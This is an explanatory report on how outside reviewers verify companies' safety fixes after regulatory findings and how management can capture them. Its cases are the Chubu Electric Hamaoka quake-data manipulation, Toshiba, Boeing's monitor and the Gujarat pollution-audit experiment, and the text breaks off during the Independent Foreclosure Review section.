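# Independent outside review of a company's safety fixes, and the risk that management controls the reviewer

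## What an outside reviewer does between a regulator's finding and its closure

When a regulator inspects a company and discovers a safety problem, it issues a finding, a formal statement that the company has broken a rule or has a weakness it must correct. The company then has to fix the problem and its causes, which is called remediation. The process ends with closure, an authority's formal decision that the company has dealt with the finding.

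Before a regulator closes a finding, someone has to check that the company has actually fixed the problem. The managers who chose the fixes are badly placed to do this, and regulators often lack the staff or the right specialists. So companies and regulators bring in an outside reviewer, which may be a person, a firm or a panel. The practice is well established in nuclear power and banking, and is also used in oil refining, energy supply, aviation and privacy regulation. Most arguments about outside review arise because the company under review usually pays the reviewer and holds most of the evidence.

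### The sequence at a nuclear plant and at a bank

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, sets out the whole sequence in one chapter of its inspection manual, *Oversight of Reactor Facilities in a Shutdown Condition* (2023). The chapter covers plants that have shut down after a serious event or a long decline in performance. The NRC (2026) still listed that version in the manual's contents at the end of August.

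Under *Procedure for Imposing Requirements by Order* in the eCFR, the online text of the federal rules, the NRC can serve a notice of violation and ask for a written reply, normally within 20 days. The company has to describe the steps it has taken and their results, the steps still to come, and the date by which it will comply in full. The NRC can also make it admit or deny the violation and give reasons. Findings about how a company handles problems are harder to close than findings about a pump or a valve, because the company can't credibly vouch for its own repair. Power Magazine's *Pilgrim's Woes Continue as NRC Increases Oversight* describes such a finding at the Pilgrim plant, where the NRC stepped up its oversight after an unplanned shutdown. The agency's regional administrator complained that the owner, Entergy, was still weak at identifying, evaluating and resolving problems.

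Managers lead the cause analysis, looking for the root cause and the extent of condition, the NRC's term for how widely the same fault occurs in the rest of the plant. Workers may know of faults that managers have missed or ignored, and can report them to the NRC as allegations. NRC staff evaluate every allegation about reactor safety, and any that has merit and risk significance goes on the list of issues to resolve before the plant restarts. The company also commissions outsiders to evaluate its safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that determine whether people raise and fix safety problems. NRC staff assess that evaluation and can carry out their own.

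Managers then write the remediation plan. NRC staff check that it is complete and decide which repairs must come before restart and which can wait. The first group goes into a Restart Checklist, which lists each repair's lead, its status and the inspection report that covers it. The NRC can also record a company's promises in a confirmatory action letter. Exchange Monitor's *NRC Begins Latest Pilgrim Oversight Inspection* describes such a letter as the planned next step at Pilgrim, after three rounds of extra inspection.

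The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, often wants an outside consultant in place before the bank writes a plan to fix its problems. Under the OCC's *Use and Review of Independent Consultants in Enforcement Actions* (2013), the consultant reports to the board of directors, and the bank then writes a plan to address what the consultant found. The board approves the plan, and the OCC must state in writing that it has no objection before the bank carries it out. The OCC has ordered outside reviews both to identify problems at the start and to test the fixes at the end.

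Managers and workers carry out the repair, and internal auditors should test it before anyone claims success. ACAMS Today, a trade magazine for financial-crime specialists, describes the auditors' job as checking both the design of the corrective action and whether it works in practice. An outside reviewer who comes in at this point makes the same checks but has had no part in the repair. At a shut-down reactor, NRC staff do most of this checking themselves. They evaluate the company's assessment of its readiness, send in inspection teams, verify every item on the checklist and hold a public meeting near the site before they authorise restart.

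A panel made up entirely of NRC officials then gives a written recommendation on whether the plant is safe to restart. The NRC's regional administrator normally decides, with the agreement of two senior colleagues. The NRC can keep the plant shut because it has stop power, an authority's legal power to keep an activity halted until it is satisfied with the remediation. Federal rules allow the NRC to modify, suspend or revoke a licence, and to do so immediately if public health or safety requires it or if the violation was wilful. The company can challenge the immediate effect, and NRC staff then have to show adequate evidence for it, but the order stays in force while the presiding officer considers the challenge.

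Restart isn't the end of it. The panel typically keeps watch for another one or two quarters, and at least once a quarter it checks whether the repairs have kept the problem from coming back. To end the special oversight, officials need to see:

- an effective long-range improvement programme;
- a corrective-action programme that people at the plant actually use;
- safe operation and improving performance;
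- adequate controls on the specific problems that put the plant under special oversight.

The closing letter also tells the company which inspections to expect over the next 18 months.

Bank supervisors at the Federal Reserve now do nearly the opposite. Guynn and Williams (2026), in *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, told examiners to assess the internal auditors' check of a bank's repair and rely on it if it is satisfactory. Examiners may run their own check only if internal audit is absent, is ineffective or has not checked the repair. The earlier version was stricter and allowed an exception only if internal audit was rated unsatisfactory. Examiners must close the finding as promptly as possible once the bank has fully fixed the problem, and they must not test whether the repair lasts. If it fails, they issue a new finding. The policy keeps findings from staying open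 long after the repair, but it also means that no examiner is specifically looking for a relapse.

Hiring an outside reviewer does not relieve the company or the regulator of responsibility. Stipano (2013), testifying to the US Senate for the OCC, said that a bank's board must still make sure the bank identifies and makes every correction it needs, and that consultants are no substitute for the regulator's own judgment.

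### Four kinds of outside reviewer

It helps to sort reviewers by who wants them there.

A company can set up a panel itself, as BP did with the Baker Panel after the explosion at its Texas City refinery. It may have real doubts about its own safety, or it may hope to avoid something worse, such as a monitor required by prosecutors. That hope is reasonable, since Galeotti (2025), in *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters*, told federal prosecutors to consider whether a company's voluntary use of consultants, auditors and other experts makes a monitor unnecessary. A similar, more recent arrangement uses embedded assessors, outside researchers who work inside an AI developer with access to some internal systems and staff.

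In other cases, the regulator requires an assessor and approves the choice, but the company signs the contract. The OCC's consultants work this way, as do most of the "skilled persons" who report on financial firms for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The OCC keeps its strictest conditions for cases of serious violations, fraud or harm to consumers. It is less strict about an expert's closeness to managers when a small bank only needs help correcting a management weakness.

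A monitor works under a court order or a settlement and reports to the court or the authority. American prosecutors use monitors to reduce the risk that a company will offend again. Under Galeotti's memo, prosecutors should not impose a monitor as punishment, or where the company's main regulator can supervise the repairs well enough. *Selection of Monitors in Antitrust Division Criminal Cases* (Assefi, 2025) provides for cases in which prosecutors only recommend a candidate to the court or the Probation Office.

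The regulator can also hire a contractor directly. In the UK, the contractor then reports straight to the FCA under the FCA's *Appointment and reporting process*, though the firm may still have to pay. The FCA's *Skilled person reviews* reports that the FCA commissioned eight reviews between April and June 2026 and contracted directly for none of them.

Internal audit differs from outside review because it belongs to the company, even when the company contracts the work out. A strong internal audit team can be blunt with managers, and the Federal Reserve has let examiners consider the team's effectiveness when deciding how far to rely on its work, but the auditors still answer to the organisation under review. The regulator's own inspectors are public officials with legal powers. An outside reviewer ordinarily has no such powers, and can only report that a repair has failed and hope that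 somebody with authority acts.

### Why regulators use outsiders, and the conflict this creates

Regulators use outside reviewers mostly for practical reasons. In its *Policy on the use of skilled persons*, the FCA commits to considering whether it has the necessary expertise and staff, whether it trusts the firm to report objectively on itself, and whether an authoritative, independent report would be useful in later proceedings. Cost is also a factor, because the firm under review pays for a skilled person, whereas investigations by the FCA's own staff are funded from its general fee scheme.

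That is arguably fair to everyone else who pays the fees, but it gives the reviewer a commercial relationship with the company whose repairs are in question. The company also has the records, the systems and the staff who know what happened. The regulator turned to an outsider partly because it did not trust the company's account, yet the outsider has to build a report largely from material the company supplies.

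Regulators try to manage this by insisting on independence. *Updating Government Auditing Standards*, from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), separates independence of mind from independence in appearance. A reviewer has independence of mind if the company's interests do not influence their judgment, and independence in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew about the relationships involved would believe that those interests do not. Appearance matters because, as the UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) points out, people who rely on an audit don't have the information to judge whether the auditor is objective, so they have to go by what an informed third party would conclude.

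The OCC disqualifies a consultant who has already reviewed the transactions in question or assessed the policies behind the violation, because that person would be reviewing their own work. It weighs looser ties by degree, because in complex cases there may be few qualified firms, and some of them will have worked for the bank before. The OCC asks for at least three years of that history.

A reviewer can be independent of managers without being independent of the board. Managers made the decisions under review, while the board oversees the managers and can properly commission a review of them. The OCC, which is strict about independence from bank management, also requires that the board receive the final report. There is good reason to let a reviewer report directly to the board. Natalia Taft, a compliance adviser to financial firms, describes how risk reports lose detail, urgency and dissent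 on their way up an organisation, until senior people receive a warning as mere context. But directors also have interests, and if the weakness lay in the board's own oversight, a reviewer who answers only to the board is not independent of the people under review.

Capture is the failure that all these rules aim to prevent: a reviewer comes to serve the interests of those under review, through pressure, payment, dependence or a shared outlook. It doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. The routes are these:

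- **Selection:** the company picks or shortlists someone it expects to be gentle.
- **Scope:** the terms of reference, the document that sets a reviewer's questions, access, reporting line and deadline, leave out the awkward question.
- **Money:** the reviewer wants the next contract, or can't afford to lose this one.
- **Access:** managers decide which records, sites and employees the reviewer sees.
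- **Editing:** managers read the draft first and press for softer wording, an opening that exists in the UK because a skilled person whom the firm appoints normally reports to the FCA through that firm, which can usually comment beforehand.
- **Closure:** someone who wants the matter over declares the problem solved and cites the review for more than the reviewer concluded.

### How to tell whether a review worked

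One test of a reviewer is whether the review found anything that managers had missed, judged by comparing the reviewer's report with the company's own cause analysis and internal audits from before the review. The test is a little unfair, since a company that has done its own analysis well may leave the reviewer nothing to find.

The reviewer also checks whether the company acted on the findings, because accepting a recommendation takes little effort. Taft complains that banks respond to findings with new policies, committees and dashboards but don't change how people make decisions. She thinks this is why the same findings return after years of expensive work. That is a practitioner's opinion and she offers no figures for it, but it suggests what to look for. Replaced equipment counts as action, as does a decision that changed because somebody objected, but a new committee might not.

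The most important test of a fix is whether the problem comes back. This test only works if someone keeps checking, as the NRC does for at least a quarter or two after a plant restarts. The Federal Reserve's policy makes the test harder to apply because a failed repair appears in the records as a new finding. Counting the old findings that stayed closed would therefore overstate how many repairs worked.

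Even if the records are good on all three points, it is hard to prove that the reviewer made the difference. There are few cases to study. Seven of the FCA's eight reviews in the spring of 2026 concerned consumer investments, and they covered several subjects. There is also no natural comparison group, because regulators choose which companies get a reviewer, and they choose the ones in trouble. The FCA considers whether a firm has had similar problems before and whether it corrected them in time. The OCC considers how severe the violations are and how much confidence it has in the managers.

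A simple comparison of firms with and without reviewers can make effective reviewers look harmful. Suppose troubled firms relapse 60% of the time without a reviewer and 40% of the time with one, while healthy firms, which never get a reviewer, relapse 10% of the time. Reviewers then prevent a third of the relapses that would otherwise occur at the firms they review. But if every troubled firm has a reviewer, the comparison shows a 40% relapse rate for firms with reviewers and 10% for firms without.

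Comparing the same firm before and after a review tends to overstate the review's effect. Reviewers arrive when things are at their worst, and some firms would have improved from there without help. New managers, extra inspections and the threat of penalties also often come at about the same time. Single cases are more persuasive when the records show that a reviewer found a particular defect the company had overlooked, and that someone then fixed it.

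## Who appoints the reviewer and sets the terms of reference

Whoever appoints the reviewer can usually also write the terms of reference and end the contract. A company with all three powers can get a lenient report without pressuring the reviewer, by hiring an honest lawyer to answer a narrow question and publishing the answer.

### Four ways to appoint a reviewer

When a company appoints its own reviewer, the board or senior managers pick the person, agree on the questions and sign the contract. Unless the contract says otherwise, they can dismiss the reviewer at will or narrow the questions partway through. They are restrained mainly by the risk of embarrassment, because a well-known reviewer can resign and explain why. A regulator can also ignore the result, so a company that wants its review taken seriously has a reason to give up some control.

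Under Bulletin 2013-33, the OCC (2013) lets a national bank propose the consultant but can block the choice. The bank first checks the candidate's qualifications, staffing, conflicts of interest, handling of documents and financial health. It also asks about professional disciplinary actions and has to explain how any would affect the job. It then sends all this to the OCC with the proposed contract and work plan. OCC staff compare the scope, resources and timetable with the enforcement action before they state in writing that they have no objection. Subcontractors go through the same process, so a bank can't get one firm approved and then give the work to another that nobody has vetted.

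That takes away most of the bank's power to narrow the questions at the start. It is harder for an outsider to notice if the bank narrows them later, so the OCC can inspect the consultant's working papers. If the OCC finds a problem with the scope or progress of the work, it directs the bank to correct the problem. If the work departs from the enforcement action, the OCC can require the bank and the consultant to change or end their contract. It can also ask for more work after the final report. The enforcement action stays in force until the bank complies with every article, so the bank gains little from a report that skips one.

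The bank is still the client, so it could dismiss a troublesome consultant. It would then no longer be complying with the OCC's order, and would presumably have to propose a replacement and go through approval again, which is a strong deterrent but not a ban.

In the UK, section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets the FCA require a skilled person's report. The FCA decides what the report must cover, whether it or the firm hires the reviewer. The firm can argue for a narrower scope but can't impose one. Only the FCA can dismiss a reviewer it has hired. When the firm hires the reviewer, the FCA's rules require a contract that lets the FCA enforce the reviewer's duty to cooperate with the regulator. The firm usually does the hiring, so British practice is closer to the OCC's than the statute might suggest.

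A regulator that appoints the reviewer has interests of its own. It may not want to pay for an inquiry into why its inspectors missed the problem, and a reviewer who hopes for more work from the regulator may not suggest one.

A court can be independent of both sides. The judge's order names the reviewer and sets the duties. The parties can suggest candidates and object to them, but only the judge can remove the reviewer or change the questions under review. However, someone has to bring a case first, and a judge with no technical background depends on the parties for candidates. Even in criminal cases against American companies, prosecutors normally choose the monitor, rather than the judge, under an agreement with the company, and the company often proposes the candidates.

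### Keeping the reviewer independent of the board

A board can hand the appointment to a committee of directors who had no part in the events. That committee then agrees the questions, receives the report and rules on any change of scope, and the chief executive stays out of it. (OpenAI's board has a safety committee, though that one is permanent.)

Finding directors who are detached enough is difficult. In 2003 a Delaware court reviewed the work of a committee of two Stanford professors who had investigated insider-trading claims against fellow directors of Oracle, the software company. Both had joined the board after the trades. The judge, Leo Strine, refused to end the lawsuit on their recommendation because one of the accused directors was also a Stanford professor, and others had given the university money or might do so. He didn't accuse the committee members of bad faith.

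Two further safeguards depend on a regulator. The reviewer can have a direct line to the regulator, to pass on findings and complain of obstruction without going through the company. The contract can also forbid the company to dismiss the reviewer without the regulator's consent. Both are needed, because a direct line is of little use if the company can dismiss the reviewer for using it. Changes of scope should require consent too, since the company could otherwise remove a question from the review without dismissing the reviewer. Some regulators go further and approve the choice of reviewer, as the NRC did with the contractors at the Millstone nuclear plant.

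If the directors took part in the events under review, a regulator, a court or the shareholders should appoint the reviewer, rather than a committee of the board. Japanese company law allows a shareholders' meeting to appoint investigators, and shareholders of Toshiba, the electronics and nuclear group, did so in March 2021. They suspected that managers had put improper pressure on foreign investors before the 2020 annual meeting. The company's audit committee had already looked into the matter and found nothing wrong. The three lawyers the shareholders appointed reported in June 2021 that Toshiba managers had worked with the industry ministry to influence how those investors voted. Reviewers with different appointers rarely examine the same events, although here the second team had the first team's work to start from.

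### Chubu Electric's two counts at Hamaoka

Chubu Electric, a Japanese power company, appointed its own outside committee in January 2026, even though its chairman, Satoru Katsuno, had been president during some of the events in question. The company's only nuclear plant, Hamaoka, is on a coast where a very large earthquake is expected, and its reactors have been shut since 2011. To restart units 3 and 4, the company had to satisfy Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) about its estimate of the strongest shaking they might face. In September 2023, after nine years of review, the NRA accepted a maximum of 1,200 gal, somewhat more than the acceleration of gravity, according to the Chinese news agency report *报告证实日本核电站地震评估造假* (新华网, 2026).

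Chubu had told the NRA that it generated 20 simulated ground motions at a time and used the one closest to their average, which it called the representative wave. The company's *報告の概要* (中部電力, 2026), a summary of its March report, describes two other methods that its staff actually used. In the first, they generated many sets of 20 and picked the set whose representative wave suited them. In the second, they picked a wave that was not the closest to the average and then chose 19 others to make it the closest. Staff began using the second method in 2018, after the NRA asked for harsher assumptions about faults near the site and the first method stopped producing a suitable wave. They might search through 2,000 waves for one that stayed within the existing design earthquake.

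Japan Today reported that the NRA heard of the suspected manipulation from an outside source in February 2025. Its staff contacted Chubu in May and held four meetings with the company. After the first, the president was told that Chubu could answer the technical questions, but not about any wrongdoing. At the fourth, in October, the NRA asked to see the contractor's original reports. Chubu's compliance department learned in late November that those reports showed the two methods, and the president learned of this on 2 December. The board set up the committee on 5 January 2026, the day the company disclosed the matter publicly.

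The authorities did not wait for the committee. The industry ministry demanded a report that same day. Nine days later the NRA used its powers under the reactor law to demand one as well, with the first part due by 31 March, as its order shows (原子力規制委員会's *核原料物質、核燃料物質及び原子炉の規制に関する法律第６７条第１項の規定に基づく報告の徴収について* (2026)). So Chubu had to publish its own count while the outside lawyers were still at work. It sorted 225 representative waves as follows:

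| Chubu's classification in March 2026 | Waves |
|---|---|
| First method, confirmed from documents | 105 |
| Second method, confirmed from documents | 3 |
| Documents don't show how staff chose the wave | 77 |
| "Other": staff reused the random numbers behind an earlier representative wave | 40 |
| Total | 225 |

In September the committee found improper practices, including false explanations and concealment, in at least 208 of 225 assessments, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). It could not judge the other 17 because it lacked material.

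Chubu's count of 108 and the committee's count of 208 are both out of 225, but they measure different things, so they don't show that the outsiders found twice as much as the company. Chubu counted waves for which the paperwork proved one of two methods, while the committee counted improper practice more broadly. If the committee's 208 cases include all 108 from March, it added 100. At most 77 of those can have come from the unresolved group, so at least 23 must have come from the 40 that Chubu had classed as "other". In that case, the committee did more than settle the cases Chubu had left unresolved. It also described a further practice, in which staff chose a technical setting so that the stronger shaking from one nearby fault would not show up. Toyo Keizai's *中部電力･不正の背後に｢原発再稼働｣への固執､調査報告書が指摘した｢独自の正当化理論｣…異論許さず不祥事の温床に* quotes the passage.

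Chubu also had evidence in March of more cases than it counted in its headline figure. People it interviewed had said the second method accounted for 80 cases, and the company published that number beside the three it could document. If those 80 don't overlap with the 105, Chubu already had evidence of 185 cases. Much of the gap between 108 and 208 seems to come from differences in the standard of proof and the definition.

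The committee added more about why it happened. Chubu had said in March that it could not yet establish who was involved, and that it had to be very careful about findings on individuals. The committee reported that from 2017 Katsuno and other senior managers berated staff over delays in the NRA's review, according to Jiji Press' *「経営層が審査遅延を叱責」＝担当者不適切行為の要因に*. It found no order from management to cheat, but concluded that the berating could drive staff to misconduct and contributed to a policy of not disclosing matters the NRA might question.

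The committee criticized Katsuno himself only mildly. In 2019 he heard of a plan not to deal properly with a whistleblower's report. The committee could not establish that he actively approved the plan, and said only that more careful judgment would have been desirable. Toyo Keizai also noticed that the committee avoided the words "fabrication", "falsification" and "fraud". It may have done so out of a lawyer's caution about proof or out of deference to the client, and we can't tell which from the wording alone.

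The committee did not keep the company's leaders in their posts. Katsuno and the president, Kingo Hayashi, resigned with effect from 30 September, though ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026) reported that neither had a direct link to the manipulation. A senior adviser who was a former president also left. The company withdrew both restart applications. Jiji Press' *中部電、さらなる困難直面＝再稼働計画、完全白紙化* reported that, according to the NRA's staff, no operator had ever withdrawn one because of its own misconduct, and a new application would start the review from the beginning.

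I would be wary of treating this as proof that a company can safely choose its own investigators.

The committee was working alongside the NRA, a regulator with legal powers, whose staff reported some of the facts first. On 1 July they said that Chubu had continued the fraud even after their inquiry began, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Continued N-Plant Data Fraud during Probe* (2026). If in September the committee had left out the concealment, it would have contradicted findings that were already public.

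### Who will verify Chubu's repairs

On 6 November the industry ministry ordered Chubu to improve its operations, and the company submitted its plan on 26 November. It penalised 13 people over the earthquake data. *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026) reported that the heaviest repayment request went to a former head of nuclear civil engineering, whom the company asked to return half of two years' pay. Hayashi escaped punishment because the company had not confirmed any direct involvement.

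The ministry had also told Chubu to bring in outsiders to verify the reforms. *中部電力、業務改善計画を経産相に提出 浜岡の地震動不正で元役員7人に報酬返納を要請* (2026), an article on the small Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, gives the details, citing the company's documents. The plan contains 36 measures. A company department tracks their progress, and an evaluation committee, which Chubu planned to set up in December, assesses the results from an outside perspective. The committee reports to the board, which tells managers to do more if it isn't satisfied. Chubu itself then reports to the ministry by 31 March 2027.

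So the company sets up the body that checks it, and the ministry hears about progress from the company. An outside director has chaired the board since October, and CNA's *Chubu Electric penalises 13 people over Hamaoka seismic data misconduct* reported that the company wants an outsider as its next company chairman. Staff can also now report wrongdoing by senior managers to the board's audit committee without going through those managers. But the account of the plan doesn't mention a way for the evaluation committee to report directly to the ministry, or a rule against dismissing committee members.

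The plan's technical audits are more promising. Outside experts will check whether they can reproduce future earthquake calculations and whether the choice of representative wave was sound. But they will catch this kind of fraud only if they ask how many other waves staff generated and threw away. Under both of the old methods, the chosen wave really was the closest to the average of the 20 waves in its set, so an auditor who reran only that set would confirm the result.

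The NRA remains the strongest check on Chubu, because units 3 and 4 can't restart without its approval. Chubu's new president, Minoru Yasui, said in October that the company would consider applying again once it had recalculated the earthquake estimates and regained some trust, according to Jiji Press' *New Chubu Electric Chief Vows to Prevent Data Fraud Recurrence*.

### Toshiba's narrow questions, and the Japanese guidelines

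Chubu's committee had a broad remit to establish the facts, analyse the causes and recommend ways to prevent a repeat. Toshiba gave its outside committee a much narrower remit in 2015. That committee, led by a former senior prosecutor, still found that Toshiba had overstated its profits by about ¥150 billion over roughly seven years, and that top executives had pressed divisions to hit unrealistic targets. The president and two of his predecessors resigned.

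Toshiba asked the committee about four areas of accounting, and the committee kept to them. It did not examine whether Toshiba was overvaluing Westinghouse, its American nuclear business, or whether the company's auditors had done their job. In November 2015 Toshiba acknowledged that Westinghouse had written down its own value by about $1.3 billion in earlier years. Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy in 2017, and its losses nearly ruined Toshiba. The committee could be right about all four areas and still leave investors unaware of the company's biggest problem.

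The Japan Federation of Bar Associations, the national lawyers' body, published guidelines in 2010 that address the risk of management controlling the reviewer. Under them, a third-party committee works for everyone with a stake in the company, whoever hired it. The company's regular legal advisers can't be members. The committee discusses the scope with the company, but it has to be wide enough for the committee's purpose and should extend beyond the misconduct to motives, similar cases, internal controls and corporate culture. If the company obstructs the work, the committee can say so in its report.

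The guidelines are voluntary, so a company can call a panel independent even if the panel ignores them. Since 2014 a volunteer group of lawyers, academics and journalists, led by the lawyer Hideaki Kubori, has tried to discourage this by grading prominent reports. Its members choose the reports, grade them individually from A to D, with F for a fail, and publish their reasons. No member gave the Toshiba report an A or a B, and some failed it. Members criticised it for leaving out Westinghouse and the auditors.

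Grading of this kind gives lawyers a reason to refuse a narrow brief, since their names are on the report. But the grades come too late to widen the inquiry being graded. The graders also work from the published report, so they can spot a missing topic more easily than missing evidence.

### The dispute over Boeing's monitor

American prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to deceive the Federal Aviation Administration about flight-control software on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft had crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A 2021 settlement let Boeing avoid trial and did not require a monitor. In May 2024 the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had broken the settlement, and in July the two sides agreed that Boeing would plead guilty and accept a monitor for three years. The department would choose the monitor after hearing Boeing's views.

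Relatives of the dead wanted the judge to choose the monitor. They had little faith in the department, which had overseen the 2021 settlement and now proposed to consult the company about the choice. The department replied that prosecutors ordinarily select monitors and that it would choose on merit.

Judge Reed O'Connor rejected Boeing's plea deal in December 2024. He objected to a clause that tied the choice of monitor to the Justice Department's diversity policy, because he thought the public had to be confident that the monitor would be chosen on competence alone. He also objected that the deal sidelined the court, which would have had little part in choosing the monitor and could not have treated Boeing's failure to follow the monitor's anti-fraud recommendations as a breach of probation. The diversity clause attracted a lot of attention, but the point about probation probably matters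 more for safety, because even an excellent monitor can't achieve much if the company is free to ignore the advice.

In May 2025 the department agreed to drop the prosecution. Boeing would pay more money and hire an independent compliance consultant instead of having a monitor. The consultant would report to the department. The department argued that the agreement secured penalties and improvements without the risk of losing at trial. Families who opposed it said that Boeing would now choose its own reviewer.

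O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. He disagreed with the department that dismissal served the public interest, and thought the agreement did too little to hold Boeing accountable for passenger safety, but he concluded that he had no authority to refuse on those grounds. He had earlier rejected a monitor chosen by the government, and Boeing instead hired its own consultant.

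## How payment affects what reviewers report

Boeing pays the consultant it hired. When a company pays its own reviewer, the reviewer's temptation to be lenient depends on how much business is at stake and on what happens to the reviewer if the report turns out to be false.

### When honesty pays

Imagine a reviewer who cares only about money and has found a serious flaw in a company's repairs. A lenient report keeps business worth B. There is a chance q that someone later shows the report to be false, in which case the reviewer loses L through fines, damages and lost clients. On average, leniency earns B − q × L more than honesty, so the reviewer reports honestly only when

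q × L > B

If a reviewer gains $5 million from leniency (B) and exposure would cost it $20 million (L), the chance of exposure (q) must exceed 25% for leniency to lose money on average. At a 10% chance, the expected loss is $2 million, so leniency has an expected net gain of $3 million.

Suppose the $5 million consists of $1 million still to come under the current contract, $2 million of later work for the same company, and $2 million from other companies that have heard the reviewer is easy to deal with. Different reforms then change different parts of the calculation:

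| Reform | What changes | Chance of exposure needed for honesty |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 25% |
| The company can't dismiss the reviewer or withhold the fee | B falls to $4 million | 20% |
| The reviewer can't work for the company afterwards | B falls to $3 million | 15% |
| An authority assigns and pays reviewers across the whole industry | B falls to about zero | About zero |
| Penalties for false reports go up | L doubles to $40 million | 12.5% |
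| A second team repeats part of the work | q rises | Still 25%, but exposure is more likely |

Because q and L are multiplied, a heavy penalty has little effect if nobody checks the reports. A firm and the person who signs its report can also have different incentives. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron, earned about $52 million from the company in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. The scandal over Enron's accounts destroyed Andersen two years later, so L was the whole firm. But the partners on the account had much more to lose than their colleagues if Enron left for another firm.

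Real reviewers care about more than money, and some slant their reports without realising it. Max Bazerman, who studies decision-making, and his colleagues have argued that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. If this is right, changing the payments might not help much.

### The Gujarat experiment

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested how payment affects what auditors report in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured the plants' emissions three times a year and reported to the pollution regulator.

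An auditor could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, but plants still shopped around for a good report. They paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while taking and analysing the samples properly cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were presumably inventing readings.

The economists worked with the regulator on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 under the old system and randomly chose the other 233 for a new one, which ran for two years:

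- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges went back unannounced to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the colleges' earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

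With a one-in-five chance of a repeat measurement for each reading, an auditor who falsified ten readings would have an 89% chance of having at least one checked, if the checks were independent. Because emissions vary from day to day, a single mismatch is weak evidence of falsification, so the bonus depended on an auditor's average error across pollutants.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. This allowed the economists to compare the reports with actual pollution in both groups:

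| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Plants in the experiment | 240 | 233 |
| Readings that falsely showed compliance | About 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' soot and dust readings just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat soot and dust readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just under" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Ordinary auditors reported most plants in that band, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean. They reported only 7% of plants as over the soot and dust limit, while repeat measurements showed that 59% were over it. The reform made false reports much rarer but didn't end them, since auditors working under it still reported far too many plants as just under the limit.

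About three in ten plants in each group filed no audit in a given year, which could have skewed the comparison. When the economists adjusted for the kinds of plants that filed, the fall in false compliance was 19 percentage points instead of 23, which is still large.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from hiring more honest firms. This result is also evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Bazerman's argument, because the same firms could report more truthfully when the incentives changed.

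About six months after the last audits, the economists had emissions measured at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the reformed system. Most of the difference was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary group account for part of the difference. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduced it to 0.11 standard deviations, though the economists thought those readings were genuine.

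The dirtiest plants had cut their emissions, but mostly not by enough to comply, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. An honest report changes a company's behaviour only if somebody is likely to act on it, and these plants had the most to fear from one. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where it found pollution above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was below one and a half times the limit.

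The economists introduced the reforms as a package because they had too few plants to test the parts separately, so nobody knows how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Auditors working under the old system also reported more accurately after the colleges had re-measured one of their plants, so the re-measuring may have helped too. Neither comparison was randomised, so both are weaker evidence than the main result.

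A bigger difficulty is that a safety culture is much harder to judge than smoke is to measure. A second team can put the same kind of instrument in the same chimney ten days later, but it can't repeat an interview with a frightened maintenance worker in the same way, and two honest reviewers may disagree about what the worker meant. A lenient judgement is therefore hard to prove false. If the chance of exposure can't rise above 5%, a reviewer with $5 million of business at stake will be deterred only by a potential loss of more than $100 million. For reviews that depend on judgement, it is more practical to reduce the business at stake (B) than to rely on catching lenient reviewers.

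### The Independent Foreclosure Review

American bank regulators relied on company-paid reviewers for a much larger job in 2011. Mortgage servicers, the firms that collect payments and carry out foreclosures, had been using foreclosure documents that employees signed without checking. The OCC, the Federal Reserve and a third agency ordered 14 servicers to hire consultants to review their foreclosures from 2009 and 2010. The consultants had to identify borrowers who had suffered financial harm and recommend compensation, which would come from the same servicers that were paying for the reviews.

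GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2013) describes the safeguards. Servicers proposed the consultants, and regulators vetted the consultants' independence and approved their contracts. The regulators later published most of the contracts, with some passages blacked out. The OCC dismissed one consultant over concerns about its independence. The consultants reviewed samples of loans, and borrowers could also request a review of their own case.

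About 4.3 million borrowers were eligible, and by December 2012 the consultants had more than 800,000 loans to review. Some files were over 2,000 pages long, and a full review could take 50 hours. Senator Sherrod Brown, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee hearing *Outsourcing Accountability?* (2013), cited reports that consultants charged as much as $1,500 an hour. Estimates of their total fees range from about $1.5 billion to $2 billion.

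GAO found serious weaknesses in how the regulators had planned the reviews. The regulators told the consultants how precise their samples had to be, but not what error rate to expect. Eight of the 14 reviews assumed there would be no errors, even though the regulators had ordered the reviews because they had already found problems.

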